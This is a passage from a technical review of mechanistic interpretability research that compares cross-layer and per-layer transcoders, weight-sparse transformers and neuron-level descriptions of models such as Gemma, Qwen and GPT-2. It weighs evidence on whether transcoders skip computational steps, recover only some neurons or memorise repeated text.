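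There is less reason to treat Gemma's neurons as known units, because nothing in the model's training required them to be readable. Several researchers have recently defended neurons as units for interpreting ordinary models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in prediction loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold. If the share for Gemma 3 4B lies between these two, the model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 10,240 neurons in a layer for each token, whereas the Sparse Transformer uses eight.

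A neuron's one job can also be unclear. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has one job, but it responds to two unrelated subjects. A transcoder with a separate feature for each subject would split a true unit, but many readers would find the two features clearer.

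The student test doesn't depend on neurons being the best way to describe the layer. If one of the layer's neurons is missing from the student, the student reaches similar outputs with different parts, but that doesn't show that its description is worse.

Both tests also stop at a single layer, so they don't measure how partial recovery affects a circuit. A rough calculation suggests that it could matter a lot. Connections in an attribution graph depend on dot products between decoder and encoder vectors. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the learned ones have the average similarities from the Sparse Transformer, and their errors point in random directions. A true dot product of 0.5 then becomes about

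$$0.709 \times 0.564 \times 0.5 \approx 0.20$$

with random noise of about 0.06 either way. The strong connection survives at less than half its size, but a true value of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04 and disappears in the noise. If most vectors are exactly right and the others useless, many connections would be accurate and the rest missing. The Sparse Transformer could show which is closer to the truth, because researchers know its neurons in all five layers.

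### Weight-sparse transformers

Another kind of readable model limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few input and output connections. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

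Nobody seems to have published a transcoder test on these models, but one of the circuits shows what such a test might look for. To close a string in Python, the model must repeat the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

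A transcoder could instead have one feature for double marks and one for single marks, each writing both signals. It would produce the same output with one active feature where the original uses two neurons. But it would hide that the model computes the mark's position separately from its kind, which is the main idea of the algorithm.

Using such circuits as the known algorithm is risky because they may not reflect how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and extracted circuits by pruning, which removes as many parts as possible while the rest still perform the task. Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Some parts did different things in the pruned circuit than in the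 full model.

In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to predict "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model on sentences where the names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits predicted the pronoun that didn't match the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right.

The weights themselves are only partly interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each sampled weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that worked reliably on the new text, as did about 10% in a sparse model by Drori. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%.

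Gao and colleagues' account of how their model counts nested brackets has stronger support, because it correctly predicted a failure. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat the nested list as flat. The unpruned model made this mistake. But most of that circuit's steps are in attention layers, which transcoders leave unchanged. For the MLP layers, the safest comparison is with the unpruned model's neurons, since pruning may have changed what the remaining neurons do.

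## Whether the mismatches appear in large language models

Researchers can't compare a large language model's transcoders with a known algorithm, except on a few tasks such as addition, but they can look for signs of the mismatches seen in small networks. A CLT that skips steps should have a surplus of features in its early layers. A transcoder that recovers only some of a layer's units should have many features that match no neuron, and one that memorises should have features for passages repeated in its training data. None of these signs is conclusive, because a faithful transcoder could show them too.

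### Active features in the early layers

A CLT feature can write to more layers with almost no added penalty, so the loss should favour early features over late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Both used JumpReLU, had 10,000 features per layer with about 12 to 15 active, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. They trained the PLTs together on one summed loss, like the CLT, so that the main difference was which layers a feature could write to.

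In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the PLTs, the number was similar in every layer. Anything unusual about GPT-2's activations at layer 0 would have affected the PLTs as well, so the cross-layer decoders are the likely cause.

This is good evidence that features move to earlier layers, but features can move earlier without skipping any steps. A feature at layer 0 of the CLT can help reconstruct 12 outputs, while a feature at the last layer can help reconstruct only one. Early features would be more useful even in a perfectly faithful CLT, because a CLT is supposed to merge features that the model repeats from layer to layer.

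Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, built with a CLT and PLTs that others had released. The prompts (60 according to the text, 45 according to the plot's caption) mixed memorised passages, handwritten prompts and ordinary sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive edge weights layer by layer. The running total grew steadily with depth for the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

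The two dictionaries came from different training runs, so part of the difference may come from how they were trained. The measure also can't distinguish skipping from merging. For example, merging the seven Copenhagen features at layer 1 moves the credit from seven layers to one even if no intermediate result is lost. Lange and colleagues recommend ablating the handoff between layers to distinguish the two cases, but they report no such experiment on GPT-2 or Gemma and call their evidence from language models preliminary.

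Zhuo and colleagues found a much less extreme pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their CLT picks the 360 strongest features for each token from all layers at once, so training determines how many each layer gets. For comparison, they trained a CLT with exactly ten active features in every layer, so its errors show how hard each layer is to reconstruct. It left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

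The CLT with the shared budget put most of its features where reconstruction was hardest. Most layers from 10 to 22 got 12 to 14 features, and layer 16 got the most, at 14.4. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of features in a layer correlated with its reconstruction difficulty at 0.85.

At both ends of the model, though, the pattern fits the prediction. Layer 3 got 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues also attribute to the low penalty for writing to later layers. Layer 36 got only 0.9. The last nine layers lost most of their features, yet the error in each rose by at most 2.2 percentage points, so features in earlier layers must supply much of their output. Lange and colleagues consider a layer with active neurons but no active CLT features a particularly strong warning sign, and the end of this model is close to that.

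A JumpReLU CLT for the same model had a similar profile, with the same peak but a wider range, from 1.35 features to 28.5. Its penalty depends only on the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't increase it. If leaving extra decoder vectors unpenalized were enough to shift features into the first layers, this CLT should have shown the shift at least as clearly as the one for GPT-2. When Hansen increased the penalty on each extra decoder vector in other Qwen 3 CLTs, the spread of features over the layers barely changed. The size of the effect must also depend on something else, perhaps the model, the number of features or the scaling of the activations. Zhuo and colleagues trained no PLTs, so we don't know how many features each layer of Qwen would need if features couldn't write to later layers.

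### Steps that survive

CLTs for language models do keep some intermediate features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form a space in their middle layers that all languages share, however much of the training text was English. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from several organisations, states that CLTs also revealed multi-step reasoning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A CLT that computed everything in its first two layers would be unlikely to show either result.

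The joint report also describes an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas lead to features that promote "Austin", but other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. These shortcuts may be real, since a model can learn that the two cities often appear together. They may also be an artefact. Features at "Dallas" could raise the scores of all Texan cities, and features at "capital" the scores of all state capitals. Together they would favour Austin without any feature for Texas. The graph alone can't show how much Gemma depends on the Texas step.

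CLTs generally beat PLTs on the replacement score, a common measure of an attribution graph's quality. On GPT-2, this was true even for CLTs and PLTs with similar numbers of parameters. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through features alone, without passing through an error correction. If 90% of every node's input comes from features and the rest from errors, a path of two steps keeps 81% of its influence and a path of five steps only 59%. A CLT can therefore score higher by skipping steps, even if it is no closer to the original model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model as an open question.

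*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) gives typical scores for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These CLTs explain 70–80% of the variance and have a replacement score of about 0.8. Their completeness score, the average share of a node's input that comes from features, is about 0.95. The Boolean CLT had no reconstruction error, so it would have scored perfectly on all three measures, even though it skipped a step.

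### Two explanations of the MIT licence

PLTs and a CLT give conflicting explanations of one prediction by Gemma 2 2B. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which the model correctly continues with "sell". In Lange and colleagues' PLT graph, one group of late features promotes forms of "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. According to this graph, the model mostly uses general grammar and adds a little memorised knowledge. The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but that feature connects almost directly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active everywhere. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features, so the model appears to rely only on memory.

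There is some evidence that the present-tense step is real. The PLT features for it were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When Lange and colleagues pushed these features in the negative direction, Gemma continued the licence with "selling". In a licence they had made up, the same change produced words such as "publishing". This shows that Gemma responds to the direction in which the features write, but it doesn't prove that Gemma takes the same step when it recites the real licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may use a lookup table here. In that case, the CLT would be right and the PLTs would include a step that Gemma doesn't take.

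### How many features match neurons

Skipped steps are mainly a problem for CLTs. The tests on known layers suggest that PLTs instead recover only some of the original units. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted the neuron features in 13 openly available transcoders, using a similarity threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. For comparison, if the neurons of Gemma 3 4B pointed in random directions, a feature's best match would have a similarity of only about 0.08.

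The table shows seven of the 13. "Early" and "late" are the first and second halves of the model.

| Model | Type | Neuron features in the dictionary, late | Share of active features, early | Share of active features, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | PLT | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PLT | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | PLT | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | PLT | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
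| Llama 3.1 8B | PLT | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features made up more than half of the active features in the late layers of seven transcoders. This count depends on the threshold and the choice of layers. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up more than half of the active features in 11 of 12 PLTs. They did not reach half in either CLT by either count. Most dictionaries contain few neuron features, but these are on average more than ten times as active as the rest. In the attribution graphs of eight of nine transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers.

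These results are better than the tests on known layers might have suggested. One reason may be that the transcoders are wider. The transcoder for the Sparse Transformer had as many features as the layer had neurons, whereas the transcoders for Gemma 3 have about 262,000 features per layer. Extra width does help a transcoder find the directions that neurons write in. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of different widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. With 32,000 features, 78% of the neurons had a feature with a matching decoder. With 256,000, this rose to 93%, and a million features brought no further gain. Under a stricter threshold of 0.9, the share was 56% with 32,000 features and 86% with 256,000.

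Matching both decoder and encoder is harder. Each neuron can be positive or negative, so a complete copy of the layer would have 20,480 neuron features. The transcoder with 256,000 features had about 14,200.

A feature whose decoder is close to a neuron's can still be active on different tokens if its encoder differs. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled features with decoders close to a neuron's from several layers of Gemma 3 4B, and checked how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active. The prediction was almost perfect where the encoders had a similarity above 0.85. Where the similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5, the typical neuron's activation distinguished the feature's active tokens from its inactive ones only about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Someone who identified such a feature from the words it promotes would be wrong about what causes it to promote them.

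Even good matches usually cover only part of a neuron's activity. At layer 22, the median neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons. The rest of the neuron's output has to come from other features or end up in the error.

In two cases where researchers have studied the mechanism separately, addition in Llama and line breaking, the important features were mostly neuron features. Line breaking requires a model to track how many characters it has already put on a line. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for position in the line followed the response of a single neuron.

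### What the other features contribute

If the remaining features also described real parts of the layer, they should help reproduce its derivatives. On Gemma 3 4B, all of a transcoder's features together had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the remaining features alone scored only about 0.05. The remaining features make up more than a third of the active features at this depth, so their low score isn't due to there being too few of them.

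No sparse replacement could reach an alignment close to 1, so 0.3 is a better score than it seems. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the alignment of the layer's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones, in the same number as the transcoder's active features. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders, and their score was most of the way to the best possible for that number of units. For Gemma 3 4B, a fair target is therefore closer to 0.5 than to 1.

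Superposition could also explain some of the gap between 0.3 and 1, since Olah expects it to add weak responses to the layer's Jacobian that a good transcoder should leave out. But it doesn't explain the 0.05 very well, because a transcoder feature that corresponds to the right combination of neurons should match the strong responses in the Jacobian, even though it matches no single neuron.

Derivatives may be the wrong test for some of these features, however. A feature that detects a particular phrase may matter mainly through whether it is active, and the Jacobian leaves out the jump at its threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe two features that seem to combine neurons correctly. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like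 "red" or "ted". One of their transcoders has features whose strongest examples all contain just the word "red". The decoder of one such feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to its closest neuron but 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons. A faithful transcoder for a layer in superposition should have many features like this.

Transcoders can also be judged by how well they preserve the whole model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. The resulting model had a much higher reconstruction error than one with transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little influence on what the model does. However, the comparison is biased towards the neurons, because their linear map was trained partly to preserve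 the model's predictions. The neurons did badly without the map.

### Features that return in a second training run

A feature that describes something real should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

| Transcoder | Features that returned | Neuron features |
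|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, most of the neuron features reappeared, and they made up a large share of all the features that did. Increasing the number of features from 256,000 to a million added hardly any stable ones. One might conclude from this that transcoders reliably learn little besides neurons.

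The JumpReLU result contradicts this. At least 54,000 of its stable features match no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. This matters because most of the openly available transcoders in their comparison use JumpReLU. The TopK transcoders may also be unstable simply because their non-neuron encoders stayed close to their random starting weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so two runs that started with different weights were unlikely to end with the same ones.

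A feature's stability across training runs also doesn't prove that it is faithful. Training two transcoders on the same data pushes both toward the same shortcut. If Olah had repeated the absolute-value experiment with new random weights, the datapoint feature would probably have appeared again, because the training data would still have contained the repeated input.

A transcoder's starting weights can change what it learns without changing the loss it reaches. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' own input directions, training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of the encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The loss therefore barely helps a researcher choose between two very different descriptions of the same layer. The Boolean and absolute-value networks had the same problem, and here it appears in a layer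 of a real language model.

### Neurons and cross-layer decoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined the two CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of its decoder vectors' total squared length that comes from the vectors for later layers. A feature that copies a neuron exactly would write only to its own layer and score 0. One that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones would score 0.8.

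The more a feature's encoder resembled a neuron's input direction, the less the feature wrote to later layers. The correlation was between −0.59 and −0.93 in every layer Shabalin and Piotrowski show. Features that matched no neuron mostly scored above 0.8 for writing to later layers, while a separate group of well-matched features in late layers scored around 0.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this and the Jacobian results as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation.

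The negative correlation is consistent with a CLT that skips steps, but a faithful CLT could also produce it. Suppose that several neurons in each of five layers contribute to one feature. A CLT feature that correctly merges their contributions would write to all five layers, and its encoder might not match any single neuron in the first layer. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would again have to ablate what each layer passes to the next.

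The Jacobian results don't settle this either, because they come from PLTs. A CLT feature may add little to the derivatives of its own layer but describe a later layer's response correctly.

### Memorised inputs

Olah's two conditions for datapoint features are pressure towards sparsity and repeated inputs. Transcoders for language models always meet the first. Whether they meet the second depends on the data and on what researchers leave out. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average size, almost all of which were the first token of a sequence. This happened to remove the most frequent exact repeat, but licences, legal notices and other standard texts can remain.

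One possible datapoint feature comes from the MIT licence. The CLT has a feature that is active at exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. It has no obvious general purpose, but Gemma has memorised the licence too, so the feature may correctly describe the model. In the online discussion of the work, Lange mentioned an unexplained finding that is evidence against such features. CLTs fail on memorised sequences, although these should be the simplest. A CLT that had memorised the same passages should do well on them.

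The licence example also shows that Olah's result is hard to apply to language models. Olah's toy transcoder wrote to only one layer, like a PLT, but for the licence the PLTs' account involved less memorisation than the CLT's. If the CLT is wrong here, its ability to write to later layers seems a better explanation than repeated data, which could have affected both kinds of transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on word pairs gives some indirect evidence about narrow features. They tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 76% of the pairs, the best transcoder feature had the pair in the example that activated it most. For single neurons, the figure was zero. Groups of eight neurons could detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the layers contain the information. A feature for a pair might therefore faithfully summarize several neurons,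 or the transcoder might have added it because the pair is common.

The same test on Qwen 3 4B suggests that such features depend heavily on the training method. The best feature matched the word pair in 22% of cases with Matryoshka training, but in only 3% with plain TopK. Both transcoders describe the same model, so at least one of them gives a misleading impression of how many units the model has for word pairs. A word pair isn't a datapoint, since it occurs in many different sentences. But the result shows that a transcoder's features for frequent text can reflect its training as much as they reflect the model.

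Measuring Jacobian alignment on passages repeated often in the transcoder's training data would be a more direct test. But Shabalin and Piotrowski measured it on ordinary web text, and their averages don't show whether alignment falls on the repeated passages.

### Do the small networks tell us about large ones?

The strongest reason to expect the same mismatches in large models is that transcoders are trained on them with the same loss. Replacing two active features with one lowers a transcoder's penalty in GPT-2, just as it does in a network with five neurons. The problem may be worse for CLTs in deep models, because one early feature can supply the outputs of dozens of later layers.

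Splitting, at least, occurs in real transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues, in their note on sparse mixtures of linear transforms, describe addition features that each cover one narrow case, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. A set of such features may give the right answers but hide the periodic structure of the model's addition. The evidence from rhymes is less clear. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as one for the rhyme itself. *The Circuits Research Landscape* leaves open whether the model works this way or the transcoder has split a single feature.

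Bigger dictionaries don't seem to solve the problem. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the size of transcoders for an 18-layer model, the transcoders' Jacobian alignment appeared to get worse. The limit on the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't fully explain this, because that limit depends on the number of active features, not the total number. A larger dictionary has room for narrower features, which may fit the outputs better but the derivatives worse.

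The main argument against transfer is that lookup tables need more features as the number of possible inputs grows. CLTs for language models lack the Boolean CLT's surplus of features, so they can't give every combination of words its own entry. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the variance that their best CLT leaves unexplained would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 90 million in total. Their CLT already has over ten times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B.

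For example, suppose a model can take any of 20 cities in each of 50 states and answer three questions about the city's state, such as what its capital is. A CLT that goes straight from city and question to answer needs 20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 features. If it first computes the state, it needs 1,000 features for the cities and 150 for the combinations of state and question, or 1,150 in total. The direct route saves one active feature per answer, but it uses 1,850 more dictionary features, which could otherwise reduce the error elsewhere.

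Attention further limits the direct route, as it does in the counting program. In the Dallas prompt, a feature can recognise the combination of city and question only after an attention layer has brought information about both to the same token.

Neither argument implies that a CLT must skip steps on every input or on none. A CLT could have a direct feature for Dallas, because texts often mention Dallas and Austin together, and use the two-step route for small towns. It would then skip steps only on common inputs. This would be awkward for researchers, who tend to choose well-known facts and famous texts as examples because they can be sure the model knows them.
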